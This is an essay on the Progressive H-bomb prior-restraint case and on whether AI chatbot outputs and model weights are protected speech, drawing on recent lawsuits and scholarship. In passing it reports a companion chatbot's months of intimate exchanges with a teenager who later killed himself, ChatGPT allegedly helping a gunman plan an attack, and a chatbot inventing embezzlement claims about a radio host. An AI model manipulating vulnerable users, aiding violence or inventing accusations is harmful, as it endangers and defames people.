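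The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. One of their experts, Theodore Postol, relied partly on an article that Bethe himself had published. Morland's *The 1979 Bethe – Kidder Correspondence* recounts how Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the government's Livermore laboratory, soon became the main defence witness. Warren considered appointing a panel of independent experts but decided that it would only give him more opinions.

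Warren made one attempt to avoid a ruling. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged the parties to settle out of court. He proposed a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, who would go through the disputed passages with both sides and report in ten days. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not agree on mediation, and he issued a preliminary injunction the same day.

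The secrecy rules then began to affect the litigation itself. Soifer, who worked on the case for the American Civil Liberties Union that summer, describes the effects in *Born Classified, Born Free* (1998). Lawyers with security clearances could not tell colleagues without them which of their own statements were secret. Officials also treated as secret the passages that Morland had underlined in his college physics textbook. In April four physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn that the government's public affidavits had revealed the information it was trying to hide, and the Energy Department classified their letter.

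### The reports on the open shelves

In May the defendants gained a new argument from Dmitri Rotow's discovery of two weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government conceded that one of them revealed the concepts it had called the essential secret. Newspapers and magazines also published guesses about the same concepts that spring. The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was out.

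Warren refused in a second opinion on June 15. He held that information enters the public domain only when the government officially discloses it, and that a clerical error is not official disclosure. Librarians had removed the reports as soon as officials noticed the mistake, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. He dismissed the press articles as too vague and speculative to compare with Morland's.

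The precedents he cited for the ruling on the library reports fit the case poorly. He took his definition of the public domain from *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), in which a former intelligence officer who had signed a secrecy agreement wanted to publish a book. Morland had signed no such agreement with the Energy Department. Two other decisions held that an earlier release does not bind the government, but they concerned people demanding documents from an agency. A court can reasonably let officials refuse to release a document again, but stopping a private citizen from repeating what anyone could read in a library is a much larger step.

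The *Knopf* court had also explained that official confirmation matters because readers discount an outsider's guess but believe an official who is in a position to know. On that reasoning, Morland's article was only a guess until the government swore that it was accurate.

### The appeal and the withdrawal

The defendants appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, and asked the Supreme Court to order that court to move faster. The Supreme Court refused, mainly because the defendants had first spent almost three months asking Warren to reconsider. Soifer notes that Justices White and Brennan dissented.

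In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper, printed a long letter to a senator from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. The letter covered much of the same material as Morland's article. The government abandoned the case, and the appeals court vacated the injunction without ruling on the merits, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* The magazine published the article unchanged in its November issue.

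A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 per cent of the court papers that had remained secret. Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone, but he did not make it pay the defendants' legal costs of about $250,000.

### Warren's reasoning

Warren's March opinion rests on five premises:

1. The article contains Restricted Data. Some of its concepts appear nowhere in public, and it explains the whole more fully and accurately than anything in print.
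2. Section 2274(b), the ban on communicating such data, applies. Publishing is a form of communicating, the defendants had reason to believe that the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the section is neither vague nor overbroad.
3. The Pentagon Papers decision does not protect the magazine, above all because Congress has passed a statute on this subject.
4. The harm is direct, immediate and irreparable, because publication would help other countries build hydrogen bombs sooner.
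5. A mistaken order against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a mistake in its favour could lead to nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

Judge Warren concluded that the article was comparable to a report of troop movements in wartime, and so fell within the exception to the rule against prior restraint that *Near v. Minnesota* had described in 1931.

### Whether a synthesis of public facts can be secret

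The government's brief, quoted in Goodale's *'Born Classified'* (1979), relied on the born-secret reading and argued that data could be "classified at birth" even if it was Morland's original work. Warren instead spent much of his opinion examining what the public could already find. He found that some concepts were new, which supports the injunction on a narrower ground than the government's theory. Under that theory, it would hardly have mattered whether the information was already public.

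He also accepted the separate argument that an author can reveal something new by combining published information. Published sources on a secret subject mix correct statements with errors and irrelevant details, and a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell them apart. An author who selects the correct pieces and fits them together can therefore save a foreign weapons programme months or years of work on wrong ideas. Warren gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, which few other people could have done.

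James Goodale, a *New York Times* executive who had been the paper's general counsel during the Pentagon Papers case, objected that every invention is a combination of facts in the public domain. If the government may stop a new combination because it is new, it may stop any original thought on the subject. He added that if writing such an article was as easy as it seemed, plenty of people around the world could do it.

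The two objections make opposite assumptions about how hard the synthesis was, but each creates a problem for the government. If it was easy, foreign physicists with state backing could do it too, and the injunction protected little. If it required rare skill, the article was Morland's own intellectual work, and the state had less claim to control it than it would have over a leaked file. The government can fairly answer the first objection by saying that a foreign state might eventually reach the same result but would lose valuable time. That answer doesn't address the second. Warren noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American test. But he also wrote that building one takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists, which may explain the small number just as well as secrecy does.

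A rule against synthesis also needs some limit, or an encyclopedia article could break it. Warren's June opinion suggests one by distinguishing an accurate, detailed and comprehensive account from passages that merely mention many ideas that might or might not be relevant. Judges could apply that test, but it penalises a writer for being right. It also forces the government to identify the correct version to suppress it. Soifer quotes the Argonne physicists' conclusion that by suing, the government "confirmed the basic ideas in Howard Morland's article".

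Morland wrote about the subject again in "Born Secret", an essay in the Cardozo Law Review's 2005 symposium on the case, *Weapons of Mass Destruction, National Security, and a Free Pass*. According to an encyclopedia article also titled *Born secret*, he compared the doctrine to a permanent gag order. The comparison is apt in one respect, since the restriction has no end date and no judge has to approve it beforehand. But it overstates the law, because section 2274 applies to an outsider only if they have the guilty state of mind it requires.

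### Publishing and "reason to believe"

Warren addressed publication in one sentence, saying he was convinced that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes printing in a magazine. Goodale disagreed. The government had used a similar provision of the Espionage Act against the *Times* in 1971, and the trial judge held that "communicates" did not cover newspapers. Justice Douglas agreed with the judge, noting that Congress had used the word "publish" in three of that law's eight sections and could have used it in the others. Goodale thought that whoever drafted the Atomic Energy Act had probably copied the older statute, and that courts should read the two alike. He acknowledged in a note that Justice White had disagreed with Douglas's reading.

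The two laws are worded similarly, but Section 2274 also forbids a person to "disclose" Restricted Data, and the Espionage Act provision does not use that word. In ordinary English, a magazine that prints a secret discloses it. A ban that covered a private letter to one foreign reader, but not an article that thousands could read, would also do little to protect nuclear secrets. Warren's reading is therefore defensible, but he gave no reasons for it, and courts usually expect clear language from Congress before they read a criminal law as a restriction on the press.

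He was just as brief about vagueness and overbreadth. He found no problem with the statute "as applied to this case", and he repeated the finding in his formal conclusions without that qualification. But an overbreadth challenge also concerns a law's effect on people who are not in court, such as a physics teacher or a textbook author, and he did not discuss them in either place.

The judge's finding on the defendants' state of mind is even weaker. Knoll had sworn that he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States. His testimony does not settle the matter, because a person can have reason to believe something and refuse to believe it. The contrary evidence was that officials had telephoned and visited the magazine to explain the danger. If such a warning is enough, the department can itself supply the mental element of the crime by contacting an author before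 publication.

Warren did not discuss that difficulty. He stated that the government had proved the point, but then explained that not all of the data was publicly available, which is a different question. Elsewhere he found only that the article "could" help a medium-sized country move faster, although the section uses the words "will be utilized". Morland later described the allegation as a formality the government needed to invoke the Act.

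### What the statute adds

Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. First, the Vietnam documents were historical, between three and twenty years old. Second, the government had shown in 1971 only that publishing them might cause embarrassment. Third, the government could now rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act.

Supporters of the injunction relied on the first of these. *The H-Bomb Secret Article*, a defence of suppression on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, describes the Pentagon Papers as a record of past events that no enemy could have used. A diplomatic history does differ from a description of how a weapon works. But Warren was wrong on the second point, since Stewart and White had both accepted in 1971 that publishing some of the documents would do harm.

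Warren called the statute the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case. It answers Marshall's objection that Congress had not authorised such orders, and raises the question that Stewart and White left open. But Congress cannot lower a constitutional standard by passing a statute. The officials in *Near* acted under a statute, and the Supreme Court struck it down. A law such as section 2280 shows that Congress regards the danger as serious and that the executive is not acting alone, but the government must still justify the particular restraint.

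Warren seems to have recognized this, because he added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute. His ruling therefore depends on his finding about harm.

### Whether the harm was immediate

When Warren described Stewart's test, he left out "surely" and added "grave", which comes from the weaker standard the government proposed in 1971. He then found that publication "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' weapons programmes.

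For that damage to occur, a government without hydrogen bombs would have to read the article, recognise that it was correct, decide to build the weapon, and have the materials and industry to do so. The article would also have to save it time, and only the finished weapon would threaten anyone. Each step is possible, but together they would take years and depend on decisions by people who have nothing to do with the magazine. Warren wrote that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, and that wise and patriotic experts disagreed completely about the danger. It is hard to see how he could believe that and also think the harm certain.

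Soifer argues that Warren really applied an updated version of the "bad tendency" test. During the First World War, courts used that test to uphold punishment for speech that might tend to produce harm, however indirectly.

A defender could say that the damage occurs on the day of publication, because the secret is then permanently lost, even if the consequences come later. Warren suggested something similar when he wrote that time itself can be very important, and cited Hitler's failure to get his missiles ready soon enough to affect the war. This argument explains why the damage would be "irreparable", but it reads "immediate" too broadly, because every disclosure of a secret would then qualify, including publication of the Vietnam history.

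Later events give the government little support, though they prove less than Morland claims. He pointed out in the 2000s that the countries with acknowledged hydrogen bombs were the same five as in 1979. The physicist Freeman Dyson had told him that millions of people would suffer, but decided in a 1984 book that the article had helped by removing the glamour from weapon design. In 2017, 38 years after the article appeared, North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. It is not known whether Morland's work made any difference to that program. Treaties, cost and shortages of material may have stopped other countries. The record therefore can't show that publication was harmless, but it is evidence against a prediction of certain and imminent harm.

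The other side can point to evidence that governments want such information. *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, the Wisconsin Project's remarks at an anniversary conference, cited the news that Libya had bought a workable bomb design and argued that the problem had become keeping such information from getting out. But Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 without having built a bomb.

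### The cost of a mistaken decision

Warren called his last consideration the "disparity of risk". He argued that people cannot enjoy freedom of speech unless they are alive, so the right to life comes first. Voters can repeal a bad law and a higher court can correct a judge's error, but nobody can reverse a nuclear war. He concluded that when the evidence is uncertain, a judge should prefer the mistake that others can fix.

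Warren's argument is natural, and much of the press initially felt the same way. The *Washington Post*, which had fought the government over the Pentagon Papers, called the case "a real First Amendment loser". But Warren compared the size of two harms and said little about how likely they were. On that reasoning, a tiny chance of catastrophe would justify almost any restraint, and an official who wanted to suppress something would only have to describe a large enough disaster. Learned Hand's formula fits Warren's approach better than Stewart's test does, but even Hand discounted the harm by its improbability.

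Warren also gave the speech little weight. He found no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he thought the magazine could make its case against secrecy without them. But the defendants' argument depended on those details. They wanted to show that an untrained reporter could find what the government called its greatest secret, and readers could not judge that claim if the findings were cut from the article. Warren was probably right that people can discuss disarmament without such knowledge, but his reasoning lets a court decide which evidence a speaker needs.

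The comparison also assumes that an injunction would prevent the harm. In June, Warren continued the order because the defendants had made "no showing" that it had become ineffective. That reversed the usual burden, since the government has to justify a prior restraint for as long as it lasts. The order no longer protected anything once Hansen's letter was published three months later.

The defendants obeyed the injunction throughout the case. Shortly before his death in 1994, Knoll wrote that he regretted not defying it. If he had, the collateral bar rule might have left him open to a contempt conviction even after winning the appeal.

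### The case as precedent

A federal trial judge's decision binds no other judge, even in the same district. Warren's ruling was also preliminary. He had to decide only whether the government was reasonably likely to win, and he concluded that publication "would likely" violate the Act. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that such findings do not bind even the same court at a later trial. This case never went to trial, and the appeals court vacated the injunction once the dispute was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

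Warren refused in 1980 to remove his orders from the record, so lawyers can still cite his opinions for whatever persuasive force they have. The March opinion is a precedent only in a loose sense, although the Free Speech Center treats it as a continuing one. It remains the only judicial decision on whether the Act covers a magazine article written from open sources, and a later judge would certainly read it. But it gives little reasoning for its conclusions on the hardest points, such as the meaning of "communicates" and the defendants' reason to believe.

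Neither side had been confident about a final decision. Goodale, who thought the government wrong, advised that it might be safer not to press for one, because the facts were unsympathetic and the courts conservative. Warren reported that many in the press feared permanent damage to the First Amendment if the case went forward. The government avoided a ruling that might have prevented it from using section 2280 to stop publication.

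The government had also made a much broader argument on appeal. According to Soifer, its lawyers claimed that the First Amendment does not cover "technical information" at all, just as it does not cover obscenity, and they apparently did not limit the claim to nuclear subjects. If a court accepted this argument, the heavy presumption against prior restraints would not apply to technical information. The Seventh Circuit did not rule on the argument.

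## Whether AI outputs count as speech

In the *Progressive* appeal, the government's lawyers argued that the First Amendment does not cover technical information, but the article they were trying to stop had a human author who wanted people to read it. When a chatbot explains the same subject, no human has written the explanation, and no employee of the company that runs the chatbot reads it before the user does. Courts therefore have to decide first whether anyone has spoken.

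An AI model has no rights of its own under current law. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat, a performing animal in Augusta, Georgia, because a cat is not a person. Any protection for a chatbot's output has to come from the rights of the company that shapes the model, the user who prompts it or the reader who receives the answer. In a private chat the user is also the reader, and relies on both the right to speak with the help of a tool and the right to receive information.

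Whether AI outputs count as speech affects which safety rules the First Amendment allows. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that it protects virtually none of the output of general-purpose models. But they accept that if the output were protected, requiring a licence before release might be a prior restraint, as might banning answers about building bombs. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that because nobody can predict a model's outputs in detail, effective safety rules have to test what the model produces and attach consequences to dangerous results before anyone is hurt. If outputs were fully protected, many such rules would face strict scrutiny or the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends imminent lawless action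 and is likely to cause it.

The free-speech organisation FIRE warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for a case about a companion chatbot, that if AI outputs were not protected as speech, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide.

### The company that shapes the model

The company claims that it acts as an editor. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, compares an AI firm's decisions about training data, training objectives and what the model should refuse to do with those of a newspaper editor or a parade organiser. It relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. A majority of the Supreme Court said in that case that choosing and arranging other people's material is itself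 expressive. Barthold concedes that the Court did not need this passage to decide the case, since it sent both laws back to the lower courts on other grounds, but the majority wrote it to guide those courts.

Barthold also relies on an episode from early 2024, when Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. He takes this as proof that people see outputs as expressing choices the company controls.

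Salib objects that a company with general influence over a model does not communicate what the model produces. A video game designer can tell a particular story through software, but the developer of a general-purpose model wants it to respond to almost any request, including on topics the staff know nothing about, and often with opinions they would reject. The engineers also do not write the rules that produce an answer. Training sets billions of numbers that no human can read, and later training on human ratings adjusts the model's behaviour only in a general way. Salib compares this to teaching good values to an unruly child, whose remarks are still not the parents' speech.

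Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 article defending a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, gives two examples of how ChatGPT's outputs can differ from what OpenAI's employees know or believe. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it. It can also name Paul as the best Beatle, even if everyone at the company disagrees.

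Barthold replies that the law has never required such close control. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade although they let in nearly everyone and did not edit the marchers' themes. The Court also cited Pollock to explain that protection doesn't depend on a narrow message that can be summed up in words, so a company does not need to have one particular message to convey.

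It does not fully answer Salib, though. Human authors wrote the library's books, the marchers chose their own banners, and Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it. In each case a person with First Amendment rights either composed the material or adopted it, whereas the company does neither with a chatbot's answer.

The company's claim is therefore much stronger for its general policies than for individual answers. If Congress required every chatbot to tell users that the 2020 election was stolen, the law would override a decision that people at the company had made deliberately, and *Moody* would be a strong precedent against it. But if Congress banned chatbots from explaining a listed weapons subject, the developer would have trouble identifying any message of its own that the ban suppressed. Barthold himself lists hacking instructions and help with illegal weapons among the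 content that firms already choose to weed out.

### The user who writes the prompt

According to Salib, the law professor Cass Sunstein thinks the outputs of today's systems are best understood as their users' speech. In a court brief, the digital rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology made the related argument that outputs can reflect the expressive choices of both creators and users. Treating outputs as the user's speech is most natural when someone uses a chatbot to draft a newspaper column, supplies the thesis and examples, and revises the draft until it matches what they mean to say.

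Salib answers that people usually prompt a model because they want something they have not thought of. When one person asks another a question, the reply is not the questioner's speech, and Salib sees no reason to treat a machine's reply differently.

This argument is persuasive when a user asks a chatbot a question, but less so when the user commissions text from it. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's draft is speaking, even if someone else wrote every sentence. Likewise, a user who publishes a chatbot's text makes it their own, and a law that stopped the chatbot from drafting it would burden the user's later speech. Salib accepts this much, and would treat outputs as tools for producing speech, like loudspeakers or theatres, and apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict them.

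Reviewing restrictions on tools so leniently has two problems. First, the Supreme Court has sometimes protected the tools of speech strictly. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because the state had singled out the press without an overriding reason. Second, intermediate scrutiny normally applies to content-neutral rules, and a ban on outputs about a listed subject is based on content.

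Salib's side can respond that such a law targets what an output does and that any effect on expression is incidental. *Lawfare* compares it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though protesters cannot burn effigies while it lasts. But the comparison works poorly for written explanations, which are dangerous only because a reader understands and acts on them, whereas a fire spreads regardless of the protesters' message.

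### The reader who receives the answer

The argument from readers' rights avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require a speaker with rights. Its leading precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American, challenged the law after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it limited the addressee's own First Amendment rights.

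Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, recounts that the senders in *Lamont* were foreign governments whose claims to constitutional protection were doubtful. In his concurring opinion, Justice William Brennan reasoned that the addressees would have had difficulty defending the senders' rights, but did not need to because they could assert their own. A chatbot's user could make the same argument even if the chatbot has no rights.

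Other decisions support the principle. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, relying on consumers' interest in knowing them. Barthold adds *Smith v. California* (1959), which overturned the conviction of a bookseller who had stocked an obscene book. Making booksellers answer for the contents of every book would have led them to stock fewer, and the public would have lost access to lawful ones. So a legislature cannot avoid readers' rights by putting the legal duty on the company that supplies the material.

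In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), an early argument that the First Amendment covers AI output, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson also rely mainly on users' rights. They accept that a model's creators may have First Amendment rights in its output, but think users' rights to listen and speak are probably more significant.

Atkinson and colleagues attack the argument at its root. They reason in four steps:

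1. Speech in the constitutional sense requires someone who intends to communicate.
2. A language model predicts likely words and intends nothing by them.
3. Its output is therefore not speech, unless the developer directed the model to produce a distinct message.
4. A right to receive speech presupposes speech, so users have at most a weak right to the output.

They add that no binding American decision has granted speech protection to something created without a human's significant, intentional involvement. In *Lamont*, people wrote the *Peking Review* and intended Americans to read it. Brennan showed that the author doesn't need constitutional rights, but the justices didn't have to consider a text without an author.

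The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Dobson Santiago would ask whether the text that reached the user carried meaning, which a court can judge by reading it. Courts protect readers largely because people need information to form opinions and govern themselves, and a voter who learns an accurate fact about a tax bill from a chatbot can use it as well as one who learns it from a newspaper. Atkinson and colleagues reply that protecting outputs would not serve these purposes and would hinder laws against misinformation. The risk of misinformation is a reason to worry about false outputs, but it doesn't show that true ones are useless to a citizen. Dobson Santiago also objects that if protection depended on what a machine can do, people would litigate the question again with every new model.

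A more practical objection is that the readers' right has no obvious limit. People learn things from blood tests, credit scores and car dashboards. If every rule about a product that conveys information had to pass heightened scrutiny, much of consumer protection law would be in doubt. Dobson Santiago would separate content, which the First Amendment covers, from functional design, which it does not, but he admits that the line is fragile. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but the alleged defect in a chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager is the words it produces.

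Even if readers have a right to receive outputs, it may be a weak one. Salib accepts that people have an interest in hearing speech from a source without rights of its own, but he would let the government restrict it for any "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. Under his approach and its rivals, the government's burden varies widely:

| Status of the output | What the government must usually show | Who favours it |
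|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | For rules based on content, strict scrutiny | Barthold |
| A tool for producing speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Salib and Lawfare |
| Unprotected speech that people have an interest in hearing | A legitimate and bona fide interest | Salib, as an alternative |
| Not speech | A rational connection to a legitimate aim | Atkinson and colleagues, for nearly all outputs of general-purpose models |

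The phrase "legitimate and bona fide" is associated with *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused entry to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal. But courts defer heavily to the government on immigration, and the academics could still read Mandel's books. *Lamont* seems closer to a ban on chatbot answers, since it concerned text that people wanted to read at home. The Court did not defer to the government there, even though the law required only that the addressee return a card. Salib's lowest standard is therefore the weakest part of his argument.

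Salib and *Lawfare* would both still limit the government's power to regulate AI. *Lawfare* says courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. It would also object if regulators rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. Salib expects rules against deadly outputs to survive most easily. He thinks rules against false and deceptive outputs would need more careful drafting, and rules against bigoted outputs would face the greatest difficulty. FIRE's warning about almost limitless power applies mainly to the view that outputs have no protection at all.

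### What courts have said

The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI outputs count as speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised part of the question in her concurrence in *Moody*. She thought that people make an expressive choice when they design an algorithm to remove posts supporting a position they dislike. She was less sure that a human being with First Amendment rights makes such a choice when a platform simply asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model determines what counts as hateful.

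Barrett did not answer her own question, and no other justice joined the opinion. She was also discussing the removal of human users' posts, not text that a model composes. Her doubt concerns the company's right as an editor and does not extend to the right of readers.

A trial judge nevertheless relied on the passage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major ruling on chatbot output. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company that built it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. It argued that users had a right to receive the chatbot's output and that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had barred suits over films and video games.

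In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because she thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that the product was defectively designed.

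Law firms and journalists sometimes reported this as a defeat for AI speech rights. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* does so in its title, although the text correctly explains that the judge declined to decide the question so early. She could have returned to it once she had evidence about how the system worked, but the parties settled in January 2026 before she did. No appeals court reviewed the ruling.

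Her reasoning also has a gap. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information, but then looked for a human who had made an expressive choice, which is a question about the speaker. Barthold and Dobson Santiago both criticise her for this. She could have held, as Atkinson and colleagues do, that readers have no right to receive something that is not speech, but she didn't develop that argument.

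Litigation in 2026 has touched on this question but not answered it. Since August 1, Minnesota law has prohibited website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic fake nude. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the ban is a content-based restriction on speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the trial judge refused on September 4 to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

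On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Judges ordinarily consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, so these judges may have seen some merit in xAI's claim. But Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was a single sentence without reasons. The judges may have been thinking of the users' rights, the company's rights or the breadth of the law, or they may only have disagreed about the delay.

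In August a California judge took a narrower view of algorithms when he refused to block a state law on social media feeds for minors. He treated a personalised feed as a reflection of the user's own interests, not as free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). That reasoning could hurt an AI company that claims to be an editor, since a chatbot also responds to what each user wants. It is less useful against readers' claims, because a feed arranges existing posts while a chatbot supplies text the user has never seen.

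### Four kinds of output

The theories differ less over ordinary uses than their advocates suggest. Suppose a user asks for a poem for a friend's retirement party and gives instructions about the jokes and the metre. The company has no plausible message in the poem. The user has a good speech claim, especially after reading the poem aloud, and the guests have an interest in hearing it. Atkinson and colleagues would probably not regard the poem as speech when the model generates it, because the developer did not direct its content. The user's recital would still be speech. A law against AI poems that mock the governor would have to fail under almost any other theory, and its obvious purpose of suppressing criticism would make it hard to defend even as a rule about tools.

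A false answer that nobody intended is harder to classify as speech. ChatGPT produced a false account that called a radio host, Mark Walters, an embezzler. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial. She held that the statement had no defamatory meaning in context, that Walters could recover no damages, and that he could prove neither negligence nor "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is).

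The last ground shows what coverage can mean in practice. The actual-malice rule, a First Amendment protection for people who speak about public figures, depends on the speaker's state of mind. When a model invents a fact, perhaps no human held any belief about it, so a public figure could rarely win. If the output is not speech, an injured person might instead argue that the company sold a defective product, without having to prove what anyone believed. Dobson Santiago notes that the Georgia court applied the usual defamation rules without deciding whether the output was speech.

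First Amendment coverage does not make a company immune from liability, however. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) favours protection for many outputs but stresses that the law can still punish content outside the First Amendment's limits. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI. A court can let such a suit proceed while assuming that the statements are speech, since defamation law has always dealt with speech.

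The theories disagree most about dangerous instructions. The company usually doesn't want to give them and has trained its model to refuse. The user may have asked out of curiosity, for a chemistry course or to hurt someone, and the text is the same in each case. On Barthold's approach, the First Amendment initially covers the instructions because a reader's right to information includes facts as well as opinions. The government then has to justify any restriction under the rules for speech that helps people commit crimes. Salib would start from a weaker right and expects a ban on deadly outputs to survive a First Amendment challenge easily.

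A federal court in Florida may have to choose between these approaches. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 Florida State University shooting alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit and two others, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

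The case for First Amendment coverage is weakest when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software, sends a command that moves money or attacks a server. The command may consist of words, but a machine executes it. No reader learns anything from it, and neither the company nor the user is trying to tell anyone anything. *Lawfare*'s comparison with a ban on fires works well here because the harm follows without anyone understanding a message. Barthold, too, accepts that the state may regulate an AI system's cybersecurity.

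Courts have begun to assign responsibility for such acts without treating the agent as a legal actor. An August 2026 post on Techdirt, a technology law blog, describes a federal appeals ruling that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. The ruling does not concern free speech, but it suggests that using an agent would not strengthen the First Amendment defence of whoever is legally responsible for the intrusion.

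The same text can be speech or conduct, depending on how it is used. A command that a model displays for a student is information, but an agent that sends the same command to a bank is carrying out a transaction. A law could restrict the transaction without restricting the display. A rule that blocks the release of a whole model would restrict both kinds of use, because the same model can attack a server and write a retirement poem. The government would then have to justify blocking the protected uses along with the dangerous ones.

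## Whether model weights and code count as speech

A rule that blocks the release of a model applies to a file of weights. It affects what people can read only indirectly, because the weights produce no text until someone runs them. The rule makes no particular answer illegal, and a developer barred from publishing the file might still be free to offer the same model from its own servers. A court could therefore decide that a chatbot's answers are speech and still treat the weights as machinery.

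Lawyers on both sides argue mainly from cases about ordinary software. Those cases distinguish source code, which a programmer writes in a language such as Python, from object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs. Programmers can read each other's source code but seldom try to read object code.

### Encryption software and export licences

In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software, which keeps messages secret, under the same law as arms exports. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption program called Snuffle. In June 1992 he sent the State Department the source code and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department denied him permission to share either the code or his academic paper, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No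 General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued. The trial judge held that the source code was speech, and she thought object code was a language too.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. He had challenged the export rules as a whole, so the court had to decide whether they were tied closely enough to expression to create a risk of censorship. Judge Betty Fletcher found that they were, and that the rules "operate as a prepublication licensing scheme". She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. She also held the licensing procedure unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not guarantee applicants a prompt decision or court review.

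Fletcher's holding on source code was narrow. It concerned encryption software "as employed by those in the field of cryptography" and relied on evidence of how cryptographers used such code. Mark and Scher write that the court declined to protect object code, but a footnote left that question open, as Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) points out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later appeals decision on gun-printing files. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a "building tool". Internet Library, a site that summarises internet cases, reports that Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but found merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

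Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced on September 30, 1999, that the Ninth Circuit had voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel and had withdrawn Fletcher's opinion. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein says the State Department settled with Bernstein, while Krause says the rehearing became moot. Either way, the opinion is not binding, although later judges still cite its reasoning.

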